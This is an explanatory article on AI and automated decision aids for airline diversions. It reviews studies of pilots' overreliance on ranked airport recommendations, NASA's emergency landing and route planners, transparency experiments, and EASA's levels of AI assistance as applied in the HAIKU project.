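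A designer choosing between recommendations and continuous support needs a direct comparison of the two, but the difference of six against four is inconclusive (two-sided Fisher test, p ≈ 0.61). The same test gives p ≈ 0.31 for recommendations alone against the combined version, six against three. The study therefore gives some evidence that recommendations alone made pilots more likely to miss the traffic, but very little that continuous support protected them.

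The researchers counted every choice of Hanover in the first row as overreliance, but the one baseline pilot who chose it had no AI advice to rely on. Two baseline pilots and one with continuous support avoided Hanover without having noticed the problem, because they preferred Berlin for other reasons, such as its shorter distance. Five baseline pilots gave traffic as a reason for avoiding Hanover, as did two with recommendations, three with continuous support and five with both. This count comes closer to measuring who noticed the discrepancy, and by that measure the combined version did as well as the plain table. The gap between five and two could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31), and a pilot set on Berlin may have had no reason to mention Hanover's traffic.

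The airline's preferences also complicate the result. Pilots who asked were told that the company preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. Because the assistant also ranked Hanover first, a pilot could take the airline's list as independent confirmation. The company's preference cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups, since baseline pilots could ask for the same list and seven of them chose Berlin. But it may have made the assistant's recommendation more persuasive.

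The pilots' comments while deciding give some idea of how they missed the traffic. In the recommendations group, five pilots considered the assistant's top few airports, and all five chose Hanover. The other three ignored the recommendations, and two of them thought of the traffic. This fits the idea that a pilot has to reason forward to think of something the software leaves out. Alternatively, pilots who tend to think of traffic may be the ones who ignore ranked lists.

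The general warning about the table evidently did not help much, since pilots still had to think of the traffic unprompted.

By this point, the assistant had also recommended two airports that nearly every pilot agreed with. The researchers had put the engine failure first to build trust, because a real system would be right most of the time. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), a dissertation that includes this study, also reports experiments in which lay people doing simpler tasks over-relied on AI more often as they got used to it. The fixed order may therefore have led more pilots to choose Hanover, though years of using such a tool would build trust in much the same way.

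Designers who know that traffic matters can add it. The group's 2023 mock-up of continuous support included a warning about heavy traffic at Frankfurt. It gave traffic less weight during a medical emergency, because the crew can declare an emergency. Factors that nobody has thought of are a harder problem. The pilot who avoided Hanover gave the example of an aircraft whose landing gear will not come down. The crew then needs to know whether an airport's fire service can lay a carpet of foam and evacuate 180 people. The pilot doubted that any system could cover every such factor.

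### A damp runway marked in red

Four of the eight pilots with continuous support chose Hanover, although their version of the assistant never recommended an airport. Its coloured marks may help to explain this. The assistant used red to mark "medium to good" braking action at several airports, including Berlin. This rating means that a slightly wet runway gives the tyres a little less grip.

Baseline pilots saw the same words without the colour. They either remarked briefly that the runway was fine or did not mention it. Many pilots with the other versions also judged the braking action acceptable but found the red hard to ignore. One pilot with continuous support said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good." She had looked at Hanover because of the red, even though she considered the runway in Berlin fine.

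The assistant's data did not include the traffic. In contrast, the pilots and the assistant had the same correct information about the runway but disagreed about whether it mattered. The pilots noticed this disagreement and thought the assistant was wrong, but the colour still influenced some of them.

The red marks also show that leaving out recommendations does not make a display neutral. Someone has to decide where yellow ends and red begins, and if the thresholds are too strict, the marks can steer a crew away from a good airport almost as a ranking would. In interviews after the flights, seven pilots said that the marks had to make sense to be useful. The obvious remedy is to set the thresholds with pilots who fly the aircraft, and it would also help to reserve red for conditions that rule out a landing.

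### Preparing before the emergency

The medical emergency was the clearest case of continuous support helping pilots prepare. A passenger had a suspected heart attack while the flight was over open sea, halfway between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Few airports were within reach, and pilots with continuous support had been able to review them in advance. Several had chosen Casablanca in case of an emergency.

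The researchers had expected resistance to Casablanca. Their focus group preferred to stay in Europe and would have flown to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife, partly because it assumed the passenger would get better treatment there. In the experiment, 14 of the 32 pilots said they would generally prefer Faro, but 31 chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer. Seven of the eight baseline pilots chose it without any recommendation, so the assistant probably did not influence the decision.

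The type of support may have affected how quickly pilots decided. Pilots with both recommendations and continuous support decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, with an interval from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster (p = 0.073). The researchers call this significant because they also accept p-values below 0.1, but by the usual standard of 0.05 it is only suggestive. The baseline group was about as fast as the groups with only recommendations or only continuous support, because checking the nearest airport took little time without help.

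Pilots who received only recommendations often started with Casablanca because it was first on the list, and then looked for reasons against it. Six of the eight pilots with both kinds of support instead used the same recommendations to confirm a choice they already had in mind.

Preparation was less useful in the engine-failure scenario. One engine failed as the aircraft was climbing out of Geneva towards London, and the pilots had to secure it before choosing an airport. This took several minutes, during which the aircraft flew a considerable distance. When the pilots returned to the table, they had to reorient themselves and could not simply use the plan they had made.

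All three versions with AI features still led to faster decisions than the baseline here:

| Version | Time saved against baseline | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 85 seconds | −4 to 174 | 0.066 |
| Continuous support | 99 seconds | 10 to 188 | 0.025 |
| Both | 119 seconds | 30 to 208 | 0.006 |

The differences between the three were not significant. Thirty of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, which was also the assistant's first choice. With little disagreement about the destination, the marks and rankings mainly helped pilots compare several airports faster.

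These times run from when a pilot opened the assistant, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot announced an airport. They leave out any time spent studying the table beforehand. That is the right measure if a passenger is having a heart attack, but continuous support may have moved some of the work to a quieter part of the flight without reducing it.

On both flights, pilots with recommendations alone took slightly longer than those with continuous support, contrary to the prediction, though the difference was not significant. The researchers' explanation is that checking a recommendation used up the time it had saved. One baseline pilot expected this, saying that with such advice "you'll probably need ages to figure it all out."

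When Hamburg closed, decision times hardly differed between the groups. Nobody was in a hurry, so pilots in every group took time to compare airports. Those with continuous support had also mostly prepared for an emergency that would force them to land quickly, whereas the closure required them to find a suitable airport near Hamburg. Continuous support may thus be most useful when the emergency resembles the one the crew prepared for.

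### Editing the criteria to test a disagreement

Pilots who received recommendations could change the criteria behind them and watch the ranking update. The researchers counted five decisions, out of 48, in which a pilot changed the criteria to negotiate with the assistant. Some objected to a preset requirement. Others wondered why the airport they favoured was missing from the recommendations, and relaxed or removed criteria they considered unimportant until it appeared.

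Most pilots then took the new ranking as confirmation. This is weak evidence for their choice, because a pilot who adjusts the requirements to suit an airport will find that it meets them. But adjusting them helps show where the pilot and the assistant disagree. If Berlin moves up the list as soon as the pilot accepts a slightly wet runway, the pilot knows which threshold was keeping it down and can judge whether that threshold is sensible. One pilot's favoured airport did not appear whatever he changed, and he reconsidered his reasoning.

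Pilots could have settled the dispute about the wet runways by editing the assistant's criteria, but they could not have added the missing traffic, because they could edit only existing criteria. One participant suggested an extra column for pilots to fill in themselves. They could have entered a warning against Hanover there once they thought of it, and kept it in view while they compared the other airports.

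Seventeen of the 32 pilots also asked what the numbers in the table included. For example, they asked whether the time to an airport covered the approach, whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve, which a crew should not plan to use, and whether the stopping margin allowed for reduced performance after a technical failure. Far fewer asked how the assistant worked. Three asked why it had recommended a particular airport, four asked how it weighted the criteria, and four asked why it had marked something.

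These questions concern a discrepancy that comparing two displays would not reveal. Suppose the table gives 45 minutes of fuel on arrival at Hanover. The crew can hold for 15 minutes if that figure includes a 30-minute reserve, and for 45 if it does not. The pilot and the assistant have the same number, but the pilot could be wrong by half an hour about how long the aircraft can wait. A precise column heading would easily prevent this, whereas an explanation of the scoring function might not mention the reserve.

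### Supporting the process or recommending an airport

From these results, Zhang and colleagues developed a design approach they call process-oriented support. The designer first finds out what makes a decision difficult, then builds software to help with that part. For diversions, the difficult part was collecting information from many sources. Thirty of the 32 pilots named the quick overview as the assistant's greatest benefit, and even the baseline version provided it. Some pilots compared the table to the one that crews at certain airlines fill in by hand when using FOR-DEC.

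The main argument for this approach is that reviewing a recommendation adds to the pilot's work. Besides making the decision, the pilot has to work out whether a finished answer fits a situation that the software may have modeled only in part. Zhang adds that support for the earlier steps can be useful even when it is imperfect, because a pilot can dismiss one bad mark and keep the rest of the table. A pilot who rejects a recommendation may have much less left to work with.

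In the 2023 interviews, Zhang and colleagues asked the eight pilots to imagine that the best-looking airport lay in a no-fly zone missing from the system's data. One replied that he would not use a system he had to question like this, since it would keep him busier than deciding for himself. But six of the eight said they would double-check its output, and five said they would first reach their own decision. The 2024 experiment, with different pilots, suggests that pilots do not always act on such intentions when they are shown a ranked list. When Hamburg closed, only three of the eight pilots who had recommendations alone ignored them.

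There is also a good case for recommendations. Seventeen of the 32 pilots found them helpful or asked for them if their version had none, while 11 rejected them or saw no benefit. Fourteen said a ranking helped them focus on good options, and six found the full table overwhelming. Four pointed out that software could correct human mistakes, for example by drawing attention to a good airport the crew did not know well. Opponents worried about losing their part in the decision. One pilot who had used the combined version imagined the reaction as "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover."

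The group's earlier studies also had mixed results. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed mock-ups of both approaches to three pilots and found a tentative preference for unobtrusive hints. When the study had grown to eight pilots, five preferred the ranked suggestions, partly because the screen was less cluttered, and two preferred the hints. Five of the eight said they would like a combination. None of the pilots had flown with either mock-up, so their preferences don't show which design would help in an emergency.

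Several pilots in the 2024 experiment suggested keeping the recommendations but changing when they appear. The assistant could ask the crew to set the criteria first, or withhold its ranking until they had chosen an airport. One captain compared this to how he treats his first officer. If he names the airport he prefers and asks for objections, the first officer will probably agree, so he lets the first officer speak first. Research outside aviation has found that withholding AI advice until people have made an initial decision reduces overreliance, but people find such systems less pleasant to use. Withholding advice also leaves them without help while they think, so the researchers would rather provide a table with marks during that time.

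The experiment did not test these suggestions, and its setting limits how far its results apply to airline crews. As in the Flight Planning Testbed, each pilot worked alone, so no second pilot or dispatcher could mention the traffic in Hanover. The researchers acknowledge that they could only roughly simulate coordination with other people, and suggest studying incident reports once such assistants are in service.

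Zhang leaves open when recommendations are the better choice. In his experiments with lay people, recommendations worked well on easy decisions, which people could often judge for themselves. Explanations also reduced overreliance when decisions were easy, but became less effective as decisions got harder. A designer might therefore offer recommendations for simple diversions and continuous support for difficult ones. But the software would have to identify the difficult ones from its own data, and Hanover looked like an easy choice because that data left out the traffic.

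## NASA's route planners: showing the crew how options are scored

Over about ten years, NASA developed software that ranks airports for aircraft in trouble, and gradually showed users more of how the software scored each airport. The Emergency Landing Planner (2007–2012) was a cockpit aid for serious emergencies such as fires and structural damage. Its successor, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (2013–2017), ran at a ground station and also covered bad weather, sick passengers and less critical faults. Brandt, Russell and colleagues give these dates in their slides for *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (2017). Both planners used hand-written formulas, not machine learning, and left the decision to a person.

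In NASA's experiments, pilots who saw more of the scoring trusted the planner more but also checked its recommendations less often. The experiments did not show whether seeing the scores led pilots to choose better airports.

### How the planner ranks landing sites

In 1989, an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and cut the hydraulic lines, so the pilots could steer only with the thrust of the other two engines. The aircraft broke up on landing at Sioux City, Iowa, and 185 of the 296 people aboard survived. Accidents like this led researchers to develop control software that helps pilots fly a damaged aircraft. As Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues explain in *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft* (2009), the next problem is where to land. A pilot's intuition is less reliable when the aircraft no longer turns or slows down normally.

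The planner starts with the aircraft's position, altitude and speed, and with the speeds, bank angles and descent rates at which it can still fly. It then finds the runways within reach and the obstacles on the way. A route can never cross terrain, but it can cross a thunderstorm, icing, restricted airspace or a built-up area, although this raises the route's risk.

Next, the planner lays a network of possible path segments over the area. The version that pilots tried in 2010 scattered 1,000 points and connected each to its 100 nearest neighbours, giving 100,000 segments. A standard search method called A* first extends the partial routes that look least risky, based on the risk so far combined with an estimate of the risk of flying straight to the runway and landing there. The planner ranks the runways from lowest to highest risk in under six seconds, so it can update the ranking as the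 aircraft moves.

Risk here means the expected number of deaths on board and on the ground. The 2009 prototype combined the risk from four parts of the flight.

| Part of the flight | Main factors | How they count |
|---|---|---|
| En route | Distance, turns, storms, icing, turbulence | Each mile and each turn lowers the chance of keeping control |
| Approach | Cloud ceiling, visibility, people living below | Visibility adds no risk above 3 miles and rules out success below half a mile |
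| Runway | Length, width, wind, landing speed, braking | The aircraft needs about 40 feet of runway per knot of speed over the ground, and up to twice that if the surface is slippery |
| Airport | Fire and medical services | Poor services make a risky landing count as deadlier |

For the en-route part, the planner multiplies probabilities mile by mile. Each nautical mile in a damaged aircraft has a factor of 0.99, in case the damage gets worse. A mile of light storm has a further factor of 0.9, and a mile of extreme storm has 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. Suppose a crew can fly 50 miles straight to an airport, with 5 of those miles in light storms, or 75 miles around the storms in clear air. Leaving out turns and assuming the aircraft is otherwise stable, the chances of keeping control are:

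- Straight: 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.36
- Around: 0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 0.47

The planner ranks the detour above the direct route. If the factor for light storms were 0.96 instead of 0.9, the direct route would score higher, 0.49 to 0.47. The designers chose 0.9 as a starting value and thought it might be too low. A crew that disagreed with such a ranking might therefore be disagreeing with one estimated number.

The figure of 0.47 is also not a believable forecast of whether the crew will keep control. Meuleau and colleagues wanted only a rough way to rank the options and did not intend to show pilots the figures. The cockpit display listed each runway's length, distance and direction, with short codes for the main risks, such as RL for runway length and CE for a low cloud ceiling. A crew could see which risks counted against an airport but not how much weight each one carried.

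### The long runway at Colorado Springs

*The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, 2011) describes tests run in 2010 with five crews of current or recently retired airline pilots. Each crew spent two days in a full-motion simulator, where the researchers simulated damage to the aircraft in cruise and let the crew choose a landing site. Crews flew some runs with the full planner, some with only a list of nearby airports grouped by runway length, and some with an intermediate version that ranked runways but ignored weather on the way and drew no route.

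Several crews chose Colorado Springs, which has a runway 13,000 feet long. The planner ranked it low because visibility was one mile in blowing snow and a strong wind blew almost straight across the runway. In the simulations, this choice was almost always fatal. The planner's first choice had only 7,000 feet of runway but good visibility and a strong headwind, and the crews that went there generally landed successfully. By the planner's rule, an aircraft touching down at 180 knots needs 7,200 feet in still air but only 6,000 feet with a 30-knot headwind.

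The dispute was over how much weight to give runway length relative to wind and visibility, and the machine's model was better than the pilots' judgement on this. But some runs used the plain airport list, so some crews that chose Colorado Springs may not have seen the planner's ranking.

In other respects, the pilots' judgement was better. They considered how rough the ground was near the approach path in case they landed short of the runway, which the planner did not. They also wanted gentler turns and a longer final approach than it proposed. The researchers concluded that the formula should give more weight to crosswinds when the rudder is damaged, and to high touchdown speeds, which can burst tyres. But the pilots seemed not to consider that the damage might get worse, and were willing to fly a long way with it. The planner accounted for that risk with its factor of 0.99 per mile.

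The full planner generally led to faster decisions when the weather was bad. In a few very difficult cases, crews took more than 20 minutes with the plain list, compared with four or five minutes with the planner. The planner had no measurable advantage in mild weather, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and easy to find. The pilots still preferred the planner in mild weather, and said it reduced their workload. The researchers acknowledge that many of these results are anecdotal, because the study had only five crews, who saw similar scenarios repeatedly and were tired by the second afternoon.

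The planner also depended on an estimate of what the damaged aircraft could still do. Engineers can work this out in advance for a known fault such as an engine failure, but not for every possible hole in a wing. An error in that estimate would affect every score on the list, and comparing the airports would not reveal it.

### Showing pilots the odds

The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner used the earlier program's method for a different user. NASA was studying airliners with one pilot on board and a "super dispatcher" on the ground who would help several flights at once. The dispatcher would have little time to investigate each recommendation, so the researchers tested what happened when the planner displayed the reasons for its recommendations.

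In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (2016), Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots play the super dispatcher. Each pilot handled 36 diversions, with six aircraft to land in each of six scenarios. All three versions of the display recommended a runway. One gave no explanation, another added the estimated chance of landing on the first attempt, and the third added both that chance and the reasons for it. In all three, pilots could look up the weather and other data the planner had used.

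The best option had an estimated chance of success of at least 80 per cent for half the aircraft, and between 40 and 65 per cent for the other half. The table shows how often pilots looked into an airport other than the recommended one.

| Aircraft | Recommendation only | With odds | With odds and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |

When the display showed pilots that a landing was low-risk, they were about half as likely to look for alternatives (p = 0.018). On high-risk flights, the display made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that pilots accepted the planner's risk estimate without accepting that it had found the best airport.

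Pilots also checked the recommended airport's recorded weather broadcast or approach chart less often when they had the odds. They checked for 62 to 65 per cent of recommendations without an explanation, and for 28 to 44 per cent with the odds, whether or not the display also gave reasons (p = 0.015). The reasons made little difference to how much pilots checked, but they may have affected how much pilots trusted the planner. *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), which analyses the trust ratings from the same experiment, reports that trust was highest with odds and reasons and lowest with neither, a significant difference overall. Trust also depended on the order in which pilots used the displays, and they tended to trust the bare recommendation less after they had worked with an explained one.

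In Sadler and colleagues' study, pilots' agreement with the planner was high throughout, between 73 and 95 per cent. It depended significantly only on risk, with pilots following low-risk recommendations more often (p = 0.046). Sadler and colleagues claim in their summary that pilots agreed more often when the planner explained more, but their statistical test does not support this (p > 0.10).

Checking less can be reasonable. A person with six aircraft to land should spend their time on the dangerous ones, and pilots who were shown the odds seem to have done this. But the experiment did not test whether pilots would catch a bad recommendation, because the recommended runway was always the best available by the planner's own formula. In a case like the Hanover diversion, a reassuring score might make pilots less likely to look further.

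Even a correct percentage can mislead. Lyons and colleagues stress that if a plane has a 55 per cent chance of landing on the first attempt, the other 45 per cent is the chance of having to break off and try again, not of crashing. Brandt and colleagues report that pilots found the planner's numbers misleading, and the team replaced them with descriptions in words.

### Visible scores, adjustable weights and agreed tasks

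By 2017, the team had developed the ground station around human-autonomy teaming, NASA's term for people and automated systems working as a team. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues set out three principles in the paper version of *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*: transparency, two-way communication, and an interface that lets the operator decide how to divide the work.

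For transparency, the station showed a table with one column for each recommended airport and one row for each factor, including risk, fuel, arrival time, distance, airline services and medical care. Where possible, the table gave the underlying fact instead of a score. In a medical emergency, for example, the planner ranked Cheyenne ahead of Denver. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne's trauma centre was three nautical miles from the runway, closer than Denver's was to its airport. A dispatcher who knew that the Cheyenne hospital could not take the patient would see at once that the ranking relied on outdated information.

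Such a table can expose a difference over facts, but only if the fact has a row.

To allow two-way communication, the planner let the operator change how much each factor counted. Sliders above the table showed the weights, and after moving one, the operator could run the search again to see whether a different airport ranked first. This could show that the operator disagreed with the planner's weighting rather than its facts, and the new weights gave the planner some information about the crew's aims. Like the criteria that pilots edited in the Hanover experiment, the sliders applied only to factors already in the formula.

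The operator could also ask for a rating of an airport that the planner had not recommended. This could correct a misunderstanding of the list, like that of the captain in the Copenhagen example, who thought the planner had ruled out Bremen.

Working agreements were called "plays", a term from team sports. The operator chose one of 13 plays, such as the one for a medical emergency, and the planner started a search with weights set for that situation. A checklist then appeared with the operator's tasks in white and the software's in blue. Alerts also showed whether the operator or someone else, such as the pilot, was responsible for acting.

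A play can reveal a misunderstanding about who is doing what. Suppose an operator assumes that the software sends the new route to the pilot, but the software only prepares it and waits. Both have the right airport, but the aircraft keeps flying towards the old one. A white line on the checklist shows the operator that the route still has to be sent. The operator also has to understand what the play is for, and participants in the first study did not always do so. The plays were simple lists, with no branches for a situation that changed halfway through.

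### Six people at a ground station

Brandt and colleagues tried these features with four dispatchers and two pilots, who sat at the ground station while members of the research team played the flight crews over the radio. The results are therefore about remote support, not a crew in a cockpit.

After about three and a half hours of training, each participant worked through two scenarios of about 50 minutes, one with the teaming features and one without. Each scenario had six abnormal events, such as a fire in a lavatory, an open cargo door or a sick passenger. Each involved about 40 aircraft according to the slides, or up to 30 according to the paper. The researchers varied the order, so practice should not have favoured one version.

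The version without the features still ranked airports, let the operator choose plays and came with a paper checklist, but it lacked the table of factors, the sliders and the on-screen checklist. Accounts of the study differ on whether it also gave short written reasons for its recommendation, so it is harder to tell exactly which features the comparison tested.

Participants strongly preferred working with the features. On a scale from 1 (without the features) to 9 (with them), their average preference was 8.67 for getting the situational awareness the task required and 8.33 for reducing workload. One participant said that no dispatcher would be comfortable "making a decision without knowing why." Participants were also more confident that they had chosen suitable airports when they had the features, averaging 7.83 out of 9 compared with 6.33 without them (p = 0.01).

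Participants' ratings of the planner's recommendations differed less. They rated the acceptability of the recommendations 6.67 with the features and 5.33 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance among six people (p = 0.12). They neither agreed nor disagreed that they would rely on a recommendation without hesitation, with or without the features. One said that the planner still "needs some TLC to be trusted." So participants became more confident in their own decisions but not clearly more willing to follow the planner, which is roughly what a designer would want. But the researchers only collected ratings on these points, and did not compare anyone's understanding of the situation with the simulator's true state.

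In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (2017), Strybel, Keeler and colleagues analysed what the same six people did. They measured how long each change of flight plan took and used cameras on the displays to record where the operator was looking.

| Average per change of flight plan | With features | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 101.2 s | 63.7 s | 0.026 |
| Looking at the planner | 53.6 s | 27.5 s | 0.009 |
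| Looking at the traffic and weather map | 38.0 s | 20.7 s | 0.10 |
| Looking at other displays | 9.6 s | 15.5 s | 0.06 |

Participants rated their workload lower with the features but took more than 50% longer to send a new plan. They spent some of that extra time moving the sliders. Even when they didn't move the sliders, they looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds, compared with 27.5 seconds without the features, though this difference was only suggestive (p = 0.08).

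The extra time may have been useful, since a dispatcher who reads the reasons for a ranking is more likely to find a mistake in it. Strybel and colleagues ask whether it led to better diversions, but they had no measure with which to answer this. During an onboard fire, a 37-second delay also adds risk.

The last row of the table may be a warning. The other displays included flight instruments and airport charts, which operators could use to check the planner's advice independently. With the features, they may have looked at these less and at the planner's explanation more. Six people are too few to be sure, but the pattern fits Sadler and colleagues' finding that pilots checked less when the planner showed the odds.

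The sliders also produced a useful record of where participants disagreed with the weights they were given. During the lavatory fire, five of the six participants changed the weight on distance. Only two changed any weight when the destination had bad weather, and only one did so in the medical emergency. When nearly everyone changes the same setting, the designers have probably set it wrong and could correct it for future flights. Most operators could leave the other weights alone.

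### Route changes that need a controller's approval

NASA's Traffic Aware Planner is a cockpit tool that helps pilots on ordinary flights find route changes that save time or fuel. It runs on an electronic flight bag connected to the aircraft's systems and the internet. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates found so far. NASA says it processes 400 to 800 possible route changes a minute. It shows pilots the most promising ones with their expected savings, and the pilots can ask air traffic control for permission to fly one.

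Unlike the assistant in the Hanover experiment, this planner accounts for nearby traffic. It receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and drops any route that would conflict with those aircraft. In manual mode, the pilot enters a route change and the software evaluates it, so the pilot can form an idea before seeing a suggestion, although the pilot can also start with the automatic list.

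Maris, Haynes and colleagues tested the tool in a small Piaggio Avanti aircraft over the eastern United States in November 2013 and reported the results in *Traffic Aware Planner (TAP) Flight Evaluation* (2014). Nine evaluation pilots, most of them senior airline captains, used it for 26 hours in the air, with a safety pilot in command. They sent 12 of its suggestions to controllers, who approved nine, or 75 per cent. All nine approved changes saved time, fuel or both. With so few requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the approval rate is about 43 to 95 per cent. The researchers did not compare these requests with ones that pilots made without the tool, so the test can't show whether the traffic check made approval more likely.

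Controllers refuse route changes because of traffic, airspace restrictions or storms. The tool had data on traffic and restricted areas, but a controller could still know more than it did. US rules did not require most aircraft to broadcast their positions until 2020, and the trial recorded gaps and delays in the data. The researchers also had to move three planned flights to a different route because of the controllers' workload, which the tool did not model. The approval count alone does not show how many of the three refusals happened because the controller had information the tool lacked.

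The tool could also miss a good route that a controller would have allowed. During the trial, it treated every restricted area in its database as permanently closed, whereas a controller would know when the military had finished using one. With no request for the controller to refuse, the discrepancy would stay hidden. NASA later described the tool as using live data on which areas are active, which should remove this problem.

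A controller has to approve each change and can check the proposal against a separate source of data before the aircraft turns, so a mistaken suggestion will often lead only to an unnecessary radio call. A crew diverting with a damaged aircraft also talks to a controller, but the controller can't judge from a radar screen whether the runway is suitable for an aircraft with that damage.

### What became of the planners

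After the 2013 trial, NASA planned further tests with Virgin America and Alaska Airlines, according to AIN's *NASA Tests New Traffic Planning App Aboard Avanti* (2015). Alaska installed the Traffic Aware Planner on three Boeing 737-900ERs, and its pilots evaluated it on passenger flights from July 2018 to April 2019 (Henderson, Wing and Ballard, *Alaska Airlines TASAR Operational Evaluation*, 2019). NASA has since offered the software to companies that want to develop it commercially.

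Alaska later adopted a different AI tool, Flyways, which suggests routes to dispatchers on the ground. In a six-month trial, it found possible savings on 64 per cent of the airline's mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32 per cent of its recommendations, according to Flying's *Alaska Airlines Optimizes Traffic Flow Using Artificial Intelligence*. The 32 per cent is not comparable with the controllers' 75 per cent, because the dispatchers were judging whether a route was worth flying, while the controllers were judging whether they could allow one that a pilot already wanted.

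The emergency planners were harder to bring into service. Meuleau and colleagues wrote in 2011 that certifying such software for airliners would be slow and expensive, and that nobody knew how to verify that it would give the best recommendation in every case. Manufacturers worried about liability would have little reason to install it. The researchers suggested running the planner on a tablet or at an airline's dispatch centre, neither of which would need the same certification. The ground-station version took the dispatch-centre approach, but as far as published accounts show, it remained a research prototype.

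Some of the same NASA researchers have since applied the teaming ideas to drones. Pradhan, Keeler and colleagues (2024) tested an assistant for a person supervising several small drones that watch a wildfire. In later work on emergency landings, Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), partly funded by NASA, describe a planner for aircraft with degraded performance that accounts for the complexity of the surrounding airspace when choosing a route. They present it as a step towards a system that would also coordinate the landing with nearby traffic over a data link.

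## A route assistant that is told the crew's aims, and the European guidance behind it

HAIKU, a European Union research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, developed an assistant that prompts the crew for its aims before proposing a new route or another airport. Operators of NASA's ground station could change how much each factor counted, but HAIKU's designers wanted pilots to state an operational intention, a high-level aim such as passenger comfort, which the planner would use to rank the options.

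In 2024, six airline pilots tried three versions of the assistant on a mock-up. They rated the simplest version the most useful, decided quickly when it offered only one route, and found one of the aims hard to interpret. The designers had based the three versions on the levels of AI assistance defined by the regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

### Six levels of assistance

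*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes four broad levels. Level 0 is background analysis with no link to decisions. At Level 1 the software assists a person, at Level 2 the two work as a team, and at Level 3 the software operates with little or no human intervention. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) describes how EASA subdivides Levels 1 to 3. The examples in the table are invented.

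| Level | Role of the software | Example in a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the person with machine learning | Estimates how long snow will keep an airport closed |
| 1B | Helps the person decide | Suggests three airports |
| 2A | Carries out tasks at the person's direction | Prepares the route to the chosen airport and reports back |
| 2B | Works jointly with the person, takes initiative and negotiates | Objects to the chosen airport, gives a reason and revises its plan after the crew replies |
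| 3A | Runs the operation, but a person can intervene | Diverts unless the crew stops it |
| 3B | Runs the operation, and nobody can intervene | Diverts and lands by itself |

A higher level means more authority for the software, not better advice.

The boundary between 2A and 2B matters most for shared awareness. At 2A, the software helps the person reach their goal, and the designers fix in advance who does what. At 2B, the person and the software pursue a shared goal and can change their strategy and division of work along the way. In the EASA wording that Kirwan quotes, "Cooperation does not imply a shared situation awareness", but "Collaboration implies the capability to share situation awareness".

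Shared awareness also matters below level 2B. A crew using a 1B planner still needs to know whether the planner's ranking of Billund relies on an old weather report. Under EASA's distinction, 2B software must be able to take in the crew's understanding of the situation and adjust. At the lower levels, the crew has to find any discrepancy itself, so it depends heavily on what the display shows. EASA covers this need under transparency, which includes telling users about a system's limitations and assumptions.

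### Stating an aim instead of setting weights

The crew communicates with HAIKU's assistant through an interface called COMBI, short for "bidirectional communication" in French. Thales, a French aerospace and defence company, first developed it for military missions in which one operator directs several drones or other intelligent systems (Thales, *EDA Defence Innovation Prize awarded to COMBI*). In *Human Autonomy Teaming From Interaction to Collaboration*, Gatti (2021) argues that operators already follow high-level intentions implicitly whenever they choose a speed or decide how to avoid a threat. If they could state these intentions directly, they would not have to fine-tune every system themselves.

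*Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, 2024) describes the airline version. The crew ranks three aims: passenger comfort, airline profitability and the pilots' own cognitive comfort, which means preserving their mental capacity. The aims form a triangle on the screen. A pilot who selects passenger comfort on the side it shares with profitability ranks passenger comfort first, profitability second and cognitive comfort last.

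The planner then shows each route with its weather, arrival time and remaining fuel, and scores it on all three aims. Pilots can ask for more detail on what contributed to a score.

Pilots cannot rank safety against the other aims. Every proposed route must get the aircraft and crew to an airport safely with at least the legal minimum fuel, and the screen shows safety as a grey bar fixed at 100 per cent. This sensibly stops anyone from trading safety for profit. But pilots can disagree about how much margin is enough, as they did over the storms in the Flight Planning Testbed. A crew that wants 20 minutes more fuel than the law requires cannot express this on the triangle, and seeing a full safety bar may lead them to think the margin needs no further discussion.

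The three versions differed in which routes they offered:

- The 1B version offered three routes, all chosen to do as well as possible on the crew's first aim.
- The 2A version offered one such route if the threat was minor, and otherwise worked like 1B.
- The 2B version offered two routes, which it selected by different rules for trading the first aim against the other two.

In every version, the pilot could have the chosen flight plan loaded into the aircraft's flight management system.

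The first of the 2B rules, "least negative impact", allows losses on the crew's second and third aims but spreads them as evenly as possible. The second rule, "best compromise", balances those losses against the gain on the first aim, so a small gain justifies only small losses.

Suppose a crew puts passenger comfort first. The table uses invented numbers to show how each route's scores differ from the present route's, in points out of 100. Hentati and colleagues explain the rules in words, and subtracting the total loss from the gain is one simple way to apply the second rule.

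| Route | Passenger comfort | Profitability | Cognitive comfort | Total loss | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | −20 | −20 | 40 | 0 |
| B | +30 | −5 | −10 | 15 | 15 |
| C | +40 | −30 | −5 | 35 | 5 |
| D | +10 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

"Least negative impact" selects Route A, because its losses are exactly equal. "Best compromise" selects Route B, which has the largest net gain.

Route A also has the largest total loss of the four. A pilot who took the name "least negative impact" literally would expect Route D, which has almost no loss. A real planner could also limit the total loss, which sharing it evenly does not do. The second rule's choice also depends on the formula. If the planner divided the gain by the loss instead of subtracting, Route D would beat Route B by 5 to 2.

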